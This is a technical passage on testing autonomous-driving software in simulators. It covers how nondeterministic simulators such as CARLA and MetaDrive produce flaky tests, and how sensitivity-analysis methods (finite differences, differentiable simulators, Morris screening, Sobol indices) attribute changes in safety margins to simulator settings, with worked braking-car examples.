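The workshop study used an older version of CARLA (0.9.10.1) and found 40 of 128 scenarios (31.3 per cent) flaky over ten runs each. The routes and the list of requirements also changed between the studies, so the increase to 43.6 per cent does not show that CARLA became less repeatable.

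MetaDrive, a lighter driving simulator, was far more repeatable. In 2026, Osikowicz and colleagues generated 1,500 scenarios and ran each more than once, and the traces diverged between runs in 71. They also ran 1,000 scenarios ten times each to compare verdicts, and only 3 were flaky. The workshop study had found no flaky scenarios in 200, which is consistent with this rate, because a sample of that size would contain none about 55 per cent of the time. The MetaDrive study is not a direct comparison of the simulators, because a different driving system controlled the car and the scenarios were simpler.

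### Where two identical runs diverge

To measure how far apart two runs of the same scenario are, the researchers treat each trace as an alternating list of observations (the sensor data) and actions (the driving commands). Each element e is a vector. They take the cosine of the angle between corresponding vectors, rescale it from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, and multiply the results:

S(τ₁, τ₂) = ∏ (cos(e₁ₖ, e₂ₖ) + 1)/2, for k = 1 to 2n

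Here n is the number of time steps, and each step contributes one observation and one action. If one run ends early, the comparison stops there. The average of S fell below 10 per cent after 12 simulated seconds in CARLA, but was still 95.4 per cent after 120 seconds in MetaDrive.

S is a product, so it shrinks as the trace gets longer, even if the runs never drift further apart. Twelve seconds at 20 updates per second give 480 factors. If each factor is 0.995, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees between the vectors, S is 0.09 after 12 seconds and 0.008 after 24. A value of 10 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the runs share a tenth of their behaviour. The cosine also ignores the length of a vector, so throttle commands of 0.4 and 0.8, both without braking or steering, count as identical. For a study of settings, the distance in metres between the car's positions at the same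 simulated time would be easier to interpret, because a researcher could compare it with the distance that a changed setting produces.

S is more useful for locating the first difference. If the first observation already differs, the simulator must have started the two runs differently. If the observations match but the next actions differ, the difference comes from the driving system. In CARLA, all 220 scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations. In MetaDrive, 58 of the 71 divergences began in the first or second observation, and 9 began in the driving system's actions. Osikowicz and his co-authors conclude that the main cause is how the simulators initialise a scenario.

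They add that CARLA could become substantially more reproducible if its developers fixed the initialisation. The data support this only weakly, because a search for the first difference cannot detect causes that would have acted later. In the three CARLA scenarios that started identically, the runs still diverged between the 9th and the 12th step, within about 0.6 seconds. Fixing the initialisation might therefore keep runs identical for only a fraction of a second.

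### Effect on a random search

Flaky tests also affect any search that uses the safety margin to decide which tests are dangerous. Amini and colleagues studied this with the simplest search, which generates random tests and records the lowest margin. One version ran each test once, while the other ran each test ten times and kept the lowest of the ten margins. Each search generated 50 tests, and the researchers ran each version 20 times. In a deterministic simulator, the reruns would have made no difference.

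Reruns made a large difference in some cases and almost none in others. With CARLA's autopilot, the version with reruns found 611 tests in which the car left its lane, compared with 203 for single runs. With BeamNG's autopilot, the counts for getting too close to static objects were 328 with reruns and 325 without. The lowest margins were significantly lower with reruns for every requirement.

This does not show that rerunning is the better strategy, because the version with reruns used ten times as many simulations. With the same number of simulations, the other version could have tried 500 tests instead of 50. Taking the lowest of ten varying margins also exaggerates how dangerous the test usually is, because the lowest is bound to be below a typical one.

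For the distance between CARLA's autopilot and other vehicles, the reported counts are 645 failing tests with reruns and none without, which is hard to believe. If 645 of 1,000 tests fail at least once in ten runs, then at least 645 of the 10,000 runs fail, and running each test once should produce about 65 or more failures on average. Either something besides the reruns differed, or the table contains an error.

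### Separating the effect of a setting from other variation

To find out how much of the variation comes from a setting, a researcher can run the same scenario several times at each of several values of θ and split the variance of the safety margin into two parts:

Var(ρ) = E[Var(ρ | θ)] + Var(E[ρ | θ])

The total variance of the margin is the average variance between runs at the same value of a setting plus the variance of the mean margins across values. Variance-based sensitivity indices extend this split to several settings at once.

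Suppose a braking test has a mean margin of 0.6 m at θ0 and 0.2 m at θ1, and that the margins at each setting have a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The variance within settings is 0.25 m². Both means lie 0.2 m from the overall mean of 0.4 m, so the variance between settings is 0.04 m². The setting therefore accounts for 0.04/0.29, or about 14 per cent, of the total variance, but it can still matter for safety. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the probability of failure rises from about 12 per cent at θ0 to about 34 per cent at θ1.

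Researchers estimate the means from a limited number of runs, and errors in these estimates inflate the apparent effect of the setting. In the example, with one run at each setting, the expected variance between settings is 0.165 m² instead of 0.04 m², and three quarters of it is noise. With ten runs at each setting, it falls to 0.0525 m², of which about a quarter is noise. A study with one run per setting cannot correct for this noise because it has no estimate of the variance within settings.

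A setting may also change the spread of the margin, as friction did in the traffic-conflict experiment with a digital twin. The split above averages the spread over all settings, so it would miss this effect. The variances at individual settings are therefore worth comparing separately.

Where the simulator accepts a seed, repeating each seed several times separates deliberate randomness from nondeterminism. The variance within a setting then splits further:

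E[Var(ρ | θ)] = E[Var(ρ | θ, k)] + E[Var(E[ρ | θ, k] | θ)]

The first term on the right is the variation between runs with the same seed, caused by nondeterminism, and the second is the variation between seeds. If the first term is much larger, using the same seeds at θ0 and θ1 barely improves the precision of the comparison, and only more runs will help.

### How many runs a comparison needs

All three flakiness studies ran each test ten times, which is too few to establish that a single test is stable. A test that fails 10 per cent of the time passes ten runs in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The probability that it passes every run drops below 5 per cent only at 29 runs. Ten passes and no failures are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure probability as high as 26 per cent.

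Comparing two settings takes even more runs. For example, 2 failures in 10 runs at θ0 and 5 in 10 at θ1 do not establish a difference between the settings, even though the observed failure rate more than doubles. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the setting had no effect. The test fixes the total at 7 failures in 20 runs and counts the ways of dividing them between the two groups. The probability that the θ0 group receives two or fewer is 0.175, and including equally extreme results in the other direction gives p = 0.35. With 2 failures at θ0, p would fall below 0.05 only if there were at least 8 at θ1.

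A difference between failure rates of 20% and 50% is stronger evidence with more runs. The p-value is about 0.10 for 4 failures in 20 runs against 10 in 20, and about 0.03 for 6 in 30 against 15 in 30.

The safety margin gives more information than the pass-or-fail verdict. In the braking example, comparing mean margins requires about 25 runs at each setting for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, while comparing failure counts requires more than 50. But if some runs pass by several metres and others end in a collision after a change of plan, the mean margin describes neither group.

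Replaying recorded failures can also mislead, because the search selected these runs for having failed. If a campaign runs 1,000 tests once, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, it records about 100 failures. If the team replays them under a new setting and 90 pass, the setting appears to have removed almost all the failures, but about 90 would also have passed at the old setting. The replay therefore needs a control group, in which the same recorded failures are run the same number of times at θ0.

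### Remedies and their limits

In synchronous mode, the simulator waits for the driving program's command before it computes the next step. This removes many timing differences but does not make every simulator deterministic. Amini and his co-authors used synchronous mode in both simulators. In CARLA, they also fixed the seeds, the traffic light timing and the types of the other vehicles, but still found the rates in the table above. They noticed that both simulators add white noise to every camera frame, which may be one reason. Synchronous mode can also hide failures caused by slow computation, unless the tester adds the delay back, as in the CARLA experiments on delay.

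Reruns work with any simulator, but they take a long time. Foster and colleagues report that their CARLA scenarios took about 13 minutes each on average, and that the longest took more than two hours. At 13 minutes per run, running a single scenario 30 times at each of two settings takes 13 hours.

As a preliminary check, Osikowicz and his co-authors recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. This is a sensible way to find out whether a simulator has a problem. If every scenario failed 10 per cent of the time, about 20 of the 30 would both pass and fail within ten runs. But the check cannot show that any individual scenario is free of the problem, for the reason given above. For scenarios with many different results, they also suggest doing at least twice as many runs as the number of different results seen.

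Machine learning can reduce the number of reruns. Amini and co-authors trained classifiers to predict, from a test's description and the margins of a single run, whether the margins would vary noticeably over ten runs. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of flaky tests found, was 85 per cent for CARLA's autopilot, 82 per cent for Pylot and 96 per cent for BeamNG. Running each test twice and looking for a difference raised no false alarms but found only 37, 44 and 71 per cent of the flaky tests, respectively.

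In a random search, the classifiers determined after each run whether another run was worthwhile. For Pylot, this reduced the number of simulations from 10,000 to 3,631, while a simpler rule based on the observed differences needed 7,391. For BeamNG, the simpler rule needed slightly fewer simulations than the classifiers.

The training data consisted of 1,000 tests run ten times for each combination of simulator and driving system. The researchers warn that a classifier may not work for another combination. Similarly, a classifier trained at settings θ0 may misjudge which tests are flaky at settings θ1, and checking it would require many of the reruns the classifier was meant to avoid.

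Another option is to shorten the failing test. Delta debugging removes part of a failing input, runs the remainder and keeps the reduction if the failure persists. It repeats this until it can remove nothing more. The original method relies on a single run at each step, so a flaky test can make it discard a part necessary to reproduce the failure.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, run each candidate for a shorter test 30 times instead of once. Because one test can fail in several ways, their method first groups the original test's failures and selects the most common group. It accepts a candidate if Fisher's exact test indicates that the candidate fails in this way at least about as often as the original, and if a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of measurements by rank, finds no significant difference between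 the failures. A faster version runs each candidate once and repeats it 30 times only when the result is doubtful or the candidate may be the final one.

The researchers tried both versions on an industrial program that assigns lifts to passengers and on a small rover that follows a track in the Gazebo simulator. The lift simulator is deterministic, but the program makes random choices. The rover's behaviour varies because of the physics engine, image-processing time and communication delays. In every case, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals. The faster version's median reproduction rate was 100 per cent on two of the three tracks and above 80 per cent on the third.

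Valle and colleagues suggest that long runs accumulate random deviations unrelated to the failure, and that shortening a test removes them. This is plausible but untested. A shortened rover test starts partway round the track, from a recorded position and heading, which may itself make the failure more likely. The acceptance rule is also lenient in that finding no significant difference between two sets of failures does not show that they are alike.

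A shorter test with less variation between runs makes the effect of a setting easier to detect, but shortening the test can also remove that effect. If lower friction makes a rover arrive at a bend too fast, a test that starts from a standstill just before the bend will pass or fail almost regardless of friction on the approach. The full test therefore still needs some runs at both settings.

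## Measuring sensitivity and attributing it to settings

A sensitivity study needs a measure of the difference between runs at θ0 and θ1, and a method for dividing that difference among the settings that caused it. The choice of measure matters because a changed setting can move a car by metres without changing whether the run counts as a failure, or move it by only centimetres and change that result.

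### What to compare

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of tests whose verdict changes between two settings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tests fail at θ0 and a different 20 fail at θ1. The flip rate is only 4 per cent, even though no test fails at both settings. Chance-corrected measures of agreement address this problem. Flaky tests inflate the flip rate. A test that fails 10 per cent of the time at both settings gives different verdicts in 18 per cent of pairs of runs.

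The flip rate also depends on which scenarios the team tests. For the braking car with its obstacle 27 m ahead and a delay of 0.5 s, the highest speed at which it stops in time is 14.6 m/s at a friction of 0.55 and 15.6 m/s at 0.65. A campaign that tests 12, 14, 16 and 18 m/s gets the same four verdicts at both friction values, so its flip rate is zero.

The change in safety margin, ρ(θ1) − ρ(θ0), can be nonzero even when the margin does not cross zero. But the margin depends only on the worst instant of a run, so a car that misses a pedestrian by half a metre at θ0 and a cyclist by half a metre at θ1 has the same margin in both runs. Averaging the change over tests can hide further differences, because increases in some tests cancel decreases in others.

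Trajectory distances compare the whole run. Three are common:

- **Euclidean distance** compares the states at the same simulated times, for example as the root mean square of |s₀(t) − s₁(t)|.
- **Dynamic time warping** pairs the states of one run with those of the other, in order but not necessarily at equal times, and adds up the distances for the pairing with the smallest total.
- **Hausdorff distance** finds, for each point on either path, the nearest point on the other path, and takes the largest of these distances. It ignores time.

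Suppose a changed setting makes a car set off one second later and then drive exactly as before. Once the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the equal-time distance between the two runs is 15 m, but dynamic time warping and the Hausdorff distance are both zero. If a pedestrian is crossing, the delay may determine whether the car hits them. The two measures that ignore timing are therefore useful for checking whether the car took the same route, but risky when other road users are involved. All three measures also require a choice of scale if the state includes both metres and metres per second.

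No measure of the distance between trajectories determines whether their verdicts differ. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes. The runs matched exactly until a collision and diverged afterwards. If the requirement forbids any contact, all five runs fail, however far apart they end. The braking car's stopping distances at friction values of 0.58 and 0.59 differ by only 0.33 m, but the verdict changes.

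The change in log-likelihood measures how much more or less probable a failure's disturbances become. In a replay with the same disturbances, it can be non-zero only if the setting affects their distribution. Suppose a failure requires five lidar errors of 0.3 m, and the setting is the standard deviation of the errors. Raising it from 0.10 m to 0.12 m adds about 1.19 to the log-likelihood of each error, so the joint density of the five rises by a factor of about 390. The trajectory, the margin and the verdict stay the same. If the simulator draws one error per step, log-likelihoods are not comparable between runs with different time step sizes, because halving the step doubles the number of terms in the sum.

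The change in failure probability is the measure closest to risk. It doesn't show which failures occur, so it would be zero for the two sets of 20 failures above. For rare failures, the ratio is more informative than the difference, since a tenfold rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 is tiny in absolute terms.

### The boundary between passing and failing

A boundary measure reports where the verdict changes along a scenario parameter x. If the margin is smooth and x* is the value at which it reaches zero, a small change in a setting moves the boundary at the rate

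dx*/dθ = −(∂ρ/∂θ) / (∂ρ/∂x)

For the braking car, with speed as x, the margin at the boundary rises by 32.4 m per unit of friction and falls by 3.07 m per m/s of speed. The boundary speed therefore rises by about 10.6 m/s per unit of friction, or 1.06 m/s as friction goes from 0.55 to 0.65, which agrees with the exact speeds above.

In a simulator that varies between runs, the boundary is a matter of probability. Bulat and his co-authors estimate it with what they call failure-boundary profiles. Each profile varies one measured quantity, such as the width of the gap between two parked cars, and records two curves. Commitment is the probability that the driving system attempts the passage, and competence is the probability that it gets through without contact. The boundary of each curve is the point where it crosses one half, which the researchers usually find by fitting a logistic curve:

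P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − x*)))

If every failing width lies below every passing one, a logistic fit has no unique slope. In that case, the researchers report the two neighbouring widths between which the outcome changes. For fitted boundaries, they resample the runs at each width to obtain a 95 per cent interval.

The parked-car test ran each driving system at 12 widths, from 3.64 m to fully closed, with three seeds per width. TFv6, which drives from camera, lidar and radar data, had a commitment boundary of 2.82 m and a competence boundary of 2.84 m, so it mostly attempted only widths it could complete. BridgeDrive attempted every width but passed cleanly only at 2.90 m or wider. Although the two competence boundaries are only 6 cm apart, TFv6 stops when the road is blocked, while BridgeDrive drives into the parked cars.

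The study compares driving systems, but the same procedure works for simulator settings by running the series at θ0 and θ1 and subtracting the boundaries. The difficulty is precision, since the interval for TFv6's competence boundary runs from 2.59 to 3.14 m. If a second series at θ1 gave an interval of similar width, the difference between the boundaries would be uncertain by about 0.4 m either way, so 36 runs per setting would miss most smaller shifts.

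Reporting a boundary also assumes that the test gets steadily harder along the axis. In another series, a vending machine and two bins stood progressively further into the road. TFv6 did not drive past them in 20 of 36 runs, and these failures began with the variants in which nothing blocked its lane. It drove past cleanly in every run only when the objects stood furthest into the road, so a single crossing point cannot describe the results.

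Bulat and colleagues also show that a composite score can mislead in such comparisons. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. At widths too narrow to pass, SimLingo hit the parked cars in every run and averaged 52.2, while the systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A setting that turned a safe stop into a collision could therefore raise the score.

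### One setting at a time

Once a team has chosen an output, the way to rank settings with the fewest runs is to move each one to the bottom and top of its plausible range while keeping the others at their nominal values. With m settings this takes 2m + 1 runs, or 2m + 1 groups of runs if identical runs can give different results. *A Practical Guide to Sensitivity Analysis of a Large-scale Computer Simulation Model* (Morton, Tejada and Zolan, 2014) recommends this as the first step for a nuclear safety model whose main output is a failure probability. It plots the results as a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top.

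If friction for the braking car ranges from 0.55 to 0.65 and the delay from 0.45 to 0.55 s, the friction bar runs from −1.35 to +1.86 m and the delay bar from −0.36 to +1.14 m, so friction ranks first. If the team were surer of friction and gave it a range of 0.59 to 0.61, its bar would shrink to a width of 0.64 m and delay would rank first. Morton and colleagues therefore insist that the ranges be commensurate, meaning that each covers a similarly plausible spread of values. They also warn that the extreme outputs need not occur at the ends of a range. For example, a moderate delay might be worse than a long one if the long one lets a pedestrian clear the road.

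The method cannot detect combined effects. The braking car, for example, collided when lower friction and a longer delay occurred together, though each was harmless alone. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) reports that researchers widely criticise using the method alone for this reason, and adds variance-based indices. The method also leaves a larger share of the possible combinations unexplored as the number of settings grows. With 16 continuous settings, all the test points lie inside the largest ball that fits into the cube of possible combinations, and that ball fills less than four millionths of the cube.

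### Slopes from finite differences

A finite difference estimates how steeply the margin changes near the nominal settings:

∂ρ/∂θ ≈ [ρ(θ0 + h) − ρ(θ0 − h)] / 2h

This takes two runs per setting. For friction in the braking example, h = 0.01 gives 31.9 m per unit, which matches the exact derivative.

Variation between runs limits how small h can be. If the margin varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the two runs are independent, the estimate from one pair has a standard error of 7 m per unit at h = 0.01 and 71 m per unit at h = 0.001, which is more than twice the slope. A larger h reduces the noise but averages over more curvature.

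Common random numbers, which give both runs the same disturbances, reduce the noise without changing h. If the two outputs have equal variance σ² and correlation c, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − c). Morton and his co-authors demonstrate the reduction on a system of four components that can fail, comparing its reliability with and without maintenance of one component. With 1,000 samples, the estimated improvement was 0.033. The 95 per cent interval was ±0.0365 with independent random numbers and ±0.0149 with common ones, so only the second interval excluded zero. Independent random numbers would have needed about six times as many samples for the same precision.

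Finite differences are unreliable when the margin jumps, as it can after a contact or a change of plan. If a jump of 5 m falls between the two runs, the estimated slope is 250 m per unit at h = 0.01 and 2,500 at h = 0.001. If the jump lies just outside the interval, the estimate misses it entirely. Computing the slope with several values of h is a useful check that takes little computation.

### Gradients through a simulator

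Finite differences become expensive with many settings. A differentiable simulator instead computes the exact derivatives of its own calculations along with the run. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, use one to find and repair failures of robots and cars. Their recursion refines the one given earlier for the deviation δ(t) by splitting the controller's reaction into its parts. With f for the physics, u for the command, π for the controller, o for the camera image and R for the program that draws it, the recursion is

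∂s(t+1)/∂θ = ∂f/∂θ + (∂f/∂s)(∂s(t)/∂θ) + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂o)(∂R/∂s)(∂s(t)/∂θ)

The last term is the controller's response to the changed state that the camera records. A sensing setting, such as lens blur, also changes the image directly, which adds a term, (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂o)(∂R/∂θ), that the published recursion leaves out.

The time needed to compute the derivatives barely depends on the number of settings. In six tasks without cameras, a run took 1.1 to 2.4 times as long with derivatives as without them. One task, a formation of five drones, had 1,280 wind parameters. A run took 0.033 seconds without derivatives and 0.054 seconds with them, whereas finite differences would have needed 2,560 runs.

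*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) uses such gradients to guide a sampler towards likely and severe failures. In one task, a robot arm pushes an object whose friction and inertia are among the uncertain parameters, though another team might have entered them as fixed settings. Across the tasks, the method needed up to half as many iterations as a version without gradients. It assumes that the simulator is differentiable almost everywhere, and Dawson and Fan warn that large discontinuities can degrade its performance. CARLA does not provide such derivatives, so Dawson and colleagues wrote their own simulator for the later driving tests. In those tests, established gradient-based methods did no better than gradient-free ones, possibly because objects that hide one another make the image derivatives erratic.

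A gradient can also be wrong while looking precise. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a step function, which is 0 on one side of a threshold and 1 on the other. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so averaging the derivative over any number of random samples gives zero, even though the function's average value changes as the threshold moves. A pass-or-fail verdict is also a step function, so its gradient is never useful, though the gradient of the margin can be.

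Many simulators replace the step with a steep ramp when modelling friction and contact, but this only partly solves the problem. Suppose the derivative is 1,000 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere, and one sample in 1,000 lands on the ramp. The true average is 1, but there is about a 90 per cent chance that all 100 samples in a set of 100 miss the ramp, giving an estimate of 0 with no scatter. A gentler ramp improves the gradient estimates but makes the simulator less realistic, so the smoothing is itself a setting whose effect needs checking. *End-to-End and Highly-Efficient Differentiable Simulation for Robotics* (2024) avoids such smoothing and reports that gradients can become highly unstable in stiff scenarios. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) still lists contact as a source of biased or unstable gradients.

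### The derivative of the failure probability

The failure probability usually changes smoothly with a setting even though each verdict does not, because it averages over many disturbances. If the setting affects only the distribution of the disturbances, p(w; θ), then

dP_fail/dθ = E[1{ρ < 0} · ∂ log p(w; θ)/∂θ]

This is the score-function, or likelihood-ratio, estimate. It follows from differentiating the integral of 1{ρ(w) < 0} p(w; θ) over w and using the identity ∂p/∂θ = p · ∂ log p/∂θ. It requires no derivative of the simulator and can be computed from existing random runs.

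Suppose a car fails when a single sensor error w exceeds 0.2 m, and the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.1 m. The failure probability is 2.3 per cent. The derivative of the log-density with respect to σ is (w²/σ² − 1)/σ, which is large and positive in the failing runs because their errors exceed 2σ. Averaging it over all runs, with passing runs counted as zero, gives the sensitivity of the failure probability to σ, 1.08 per metre. Raising σ to 0.11 m should therefore add about 1.1 percentage points. The exact failure probability at that setting is 3.5 per cent.

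Friction does not work this way. It changes what the car does in response to a disturbance and leaves the probability of the disturbance alone. Log p then does not contain θ, its derivative is zero in every run, and the formula gives zero whatever the true effect. The real change comes from runs near the boundary whose margins move across zero:

dP_fail/dθ = −g(0) · E[∂ρ/∂θ | ρ = 0]

Here g(0) is the probability density of the margin at zero. Suppose friction in the braking example is a setting fixed at 0.6 and the delay is a random disturbance distributed uniformly between 0.45 and 0.55 s. The run fails if the delay exceeds 0.526 s, so the failure probability is 24 per cent. The density g(0) is 0.667 per metre and the margin rises by 31.9 m per unit of friction, so the derivative of the failure probability with respect to friction is about −21. Lowering friction by 0.01 therefore raises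 the failure probability by about 21 percentage points. The score-function estimate of this derivative would be zero.

Reinforcement learning can use the score-function estimate because it adjusts parameters that determine the distribution of a program's actions, while the physics stays fixed. A sensitivity study can use the same estimate by drawing friction from a distribution and differentiating with respect to the distribution's mean, but the result then describes a range of friction values instead of one. Alternatively, the team can estimate P_fail at two friction values with common random numbers and divide the difference in P_fail by the difference in friction.

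Even for disturbance settings, the estimate can be biased or noisy. If errors are uniform between −a and a, widening the range allows errors that were previously impossible, so no existing run contains them. The formula then gives −P_fail/a, a fall in the failure probability, even if the new errors would all cause collisions. The estimate also gets noisier as the number of random draws per run increases, because each draw adds a term to the log-density.

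### Screening many settings

Slopes describe one point in the space of settings. Morris screening measures changes at many points and is still cheap enough for slow simulators. It scales every setting to run from 0 to 1, places a grid of evenly spaced levels on that range, and starts from a random grid point. It then changes one setting by a step Δ, keeps the change, alters the next setting, and continues until it has changed each setting once. Each change gives an elementary effect:

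E_i = [ρ(θ with setting i raised by Δ) − ρ(θ)] / Δ

*Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) recommends an even number of levels, q, and a step of q/(2(q − 1)), which is two thirds of the range when there are four levels. One pass through m settings takes m + 1 runs, so r passes from different random starts take r(m + 1) runs.

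For each setting, the analyst plots the mean of the elementary effects against their standard deviation. Many analysts average the absolute values so that positive and negative effects do not cancel. In the braking example, the effect of the delay is −1.5 m across its range wherever the pass starts, so its standard deviation is zero. The effect of friction is 3.4 m from the lowest level and 3.0 m from the next, because friction matters more when it is low. A standard deviation can be large because the setting acts non-linearly or because its effect depends on other settings. If the simulator varies between runs, noise can also be a cause, and Morris screening cannot separate these causes without repeated runs.

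Screening can wrongly dismiss a setting that has an effect only in a small region, if no pass enters that region. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an adaptive variant that reduces this risk by doing additional runs on the settings that seem unimportant.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of an output among the settings. They need a probability distribution for each setting, which expresses how uncertain the team is about it. The first-order index of setting i is

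S_i = Var(E[ρ | θ_i]) / Var(ρ)

It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the team learned the true value of θ_i. The total index also counts every interaction in which the setting takes part:

T_i = 1 − Var(E[ρ | all settings except θ_i]) / Var(ρ)

A setting with a high total index and a low first-order index matters mainly in combination with others.

The usual estimator, pick-and-freeze, draws two independent random sets of settings. It runs the simulator on the first set, then on a mixture that keeps setting i from the first set and takes all others from the second. If the two outputs are strongly correlated across N such pairs of sets, setting i determines much of the result. Estimating all first-order and total indices for m settings takes N(m + 2) runs.

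The table compares the time needed for 16 settings, the number Schlichting and colleagues varied, assuming the 13 minutes per run that Foster and colleagues measured in CARLA.

| Method | Number of runs | Runs for 16 settings | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, low and high | 2m + 1 | 33 | 7 hours |
| Morris, 10 passes | 10(m + 1) | 170 | 1.5 days |
| Sobol, N = 1,000 | 1,000(m + 2) | 18,000 | 163 days |

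Published studies have similar ratios. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates that a variance-based analysis of 12 inputs needs 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as Morris screening. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) uses Morris screening for its computationally demanding blood-flow model, citing evidence that the rankings agree well with total Sobol indices. That agreement is empirical. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) notes that there is no formal proof and offers upper bounds on the total indices, based on averaged squared derivatives, which are good for ruling settings out. In the braking example, the bound on the delay's total index is 22 per cent, close to the true 18, but the bound for friction exceeds 100 per cent and is useless.

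### Indices for the braking car

Let friction be uniform between 0.55 and 0.65 and the delay uniform between 0.45 and 0.55 s, independently of each other. Each range has a width of 0.1, so each setting has a variance of 0.1²/12 = 0.000833 in its own units. Near the nominal values the margin changes by 31.86 m per unit of friction and by −15 m per second of delay. The linearised variance is therefore

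Var(ρ) ≈ 31.86² · 0.000833 + 15² · 0.000833 = 0.846 + 0.188 = 1.033 m²

Friction accounts for 82 per cent and delay for 18 per cent. The exact formula gives the same percentages. The margin is the sum of one term that depends on friction and one that depends on delay, so the two settings do not interact and the total indices equal the first-order indices.

The nominal run passes, but for a given delay τ, the car collides if friction is below 11.47/(27 − 15τ). This threshold rises from 0.566 at the shortest delay to 0.612 at the longest and averages 0.588, so 38 per cent of the surrounding combinations of friction and delay fail.

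The indices change when the output is the pass/fail verdict instead of the margin. If a failure is coded as 1 and a pass as 0, the variance of the output is 0.384 · 0.616 = 0.237.

| Output | Friction, first-order | Delay, first-order | Interaction | Friction, total | Delay, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 82% | 18% | 0% | 82% | 18% |
| Verdict | 68% | 7% | 25% | 93% | 32% |

The interaction comes entirely from the threshold. Whatever the delay, the car always collides at a friction of 0.56 and never collides at 0.62. The delay determines the outcome only between those values. Learning the delay alone would therefore remove little of the uncertainty about whether the car collides, but it would settle the question if friction were already known to be near 0.59.

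Random variation between runs distorts the indices in another way. If it adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m to the margin in every run, the first-order indices fall to 66 per cent for friction and 15 per cent for delay. The standard total indices become 85 and 34 per cent, because subtracting from 1 counts the noise as part of every setting's effect. An analyst who saw 15 and 34 per cent for delay might wrongly conclude that it interacts with friction. Repeated runs allow the analyst to correct this.

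An index also depends on how finely the analyst divides the settings. *CableTract* (2026), a design study for a farm robot, used 10,752 simulator runs to compute the indices of 20 inputs. After the study replaced a single drivetrain efficiency with its components, no input had a total index above about 0.25 for land worked per day. Nine camera settings could likewise each look unimportant even though the camera as a whole matters. Computing one index for the group avoids this problem.

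The indices assume that the settings are independent. If a simulator's wet-road preset changes friction and camera glare together, sampling from that preset cannot show whether friction or glare caused a failure.

### Surrogates and existing runs

A surrogate model is a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of simulator runs. Once it is fitted, calculating Sobol indices from it takes almost no further computing time. *GAS* (2022) does this for autonomous vehicles, replacing the perception network, controller and vehicle with a polynomial and deriving the indices from it.

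The linearised braking formula is also a surrogate. It predicts that 37.9 per cent of the settings fail, while the exact figure is 38.4 per cent. But an approximation that is accurate on average can still be wrong where the verdict changes. In this example, about 6 per cent of the settings have a margin within 0.1 m of zero, so a surrogate with errors of 0.1 m could misjudge any of them. Smooth surrogates also blur jumps in the margin. Dawson and colleagues point out that when failures are rare, the data used to fit a surrogate of the whole system seldom contain enough of them. A sensible precaution is to rerun the real simulator at the settings where the surrogate predicts a margin near zero.

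Teams often have runs left over from earlier work in which several settings changed at once. Foster and colleagues show how to use such data for CARLA. They first draw a diagram of which variables can affect which, use it to decide what the analysis must control for, and then fit a regression such as

Y = aX + bZ + cXZ + d

In a regression that includes the terms aX and cXZ, raising X by one unit changes Y by a + cZ, so the effect of one setting can depend on another. If an unrecorded variable influences both X and Y, a third variable that affects Y only through X can sometimes be used to estimate the effect of X on Y. That effect equals the third variable's effect on Y divided by its effect on X, provided that the relationships are linear and the third variable is unrelated to the unrecorded one. The approach requires a correct causal diagram and data that include every value of interest.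 If a team lowered friction only on the day it also upgraded the simulator, the regression cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### Rare failures

The variance of the margin reflects mostly ordinary runs, so sensitivity indices based on it can point to the wrong setting when failures are rare. Suppose friction varies a car's margin uniformly between 1 and 9 m. A lidar setting has no effect in 999 cases out of 1,000, but in the remaining case the car overlooks a pedestrian and the margin falls by 10 m. Friction contributes a variance of 5.33 m² and the lidar setting 0.10 m², so friction explains 98 per cent of the variance. Yet the lidar setting causes every failure, and no value of friction causes or prevents one.

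*Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (Raguet and Marrel, 2018) distinguishes two alternatives. Target sensitivity analysis measures which inputs influence whether a failure occurs, for example with Sobol indices of the verdict. Conditional sensitivity analysis measures which inputs influence the outcome within the failing runs. In the example, the target index is 100 per cent for the lidar setting and zero for friction, but among the failures, friction accounts for all the variation in how far the margin falls below zero. A team needs the target index if it wants to prevent the failure and the conditional index if it wants to limit the severity.

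Estimating either index is hard because few runs fail. With a failure probability of one in 1,000, a base sample of 1,000 runs contains one failure on average. Raguet and Marrel suggest adapting rare-event methods such as importance sampling.

Regional sensitivity analysis, an older technique, compares the values of a setting in failing runs with those in passing runs. The usual measure is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the braking example, 91 per cent of failing runs have a friction below 0.593, compared with 14 per cent of passing runs, a gap of 0.77. For the delay, the largest gap is 0.24. The technique needs only a random sample of failing runs and a random sample of passing runs, but it examines one setting at a time and so misses the effects of settings in combination.

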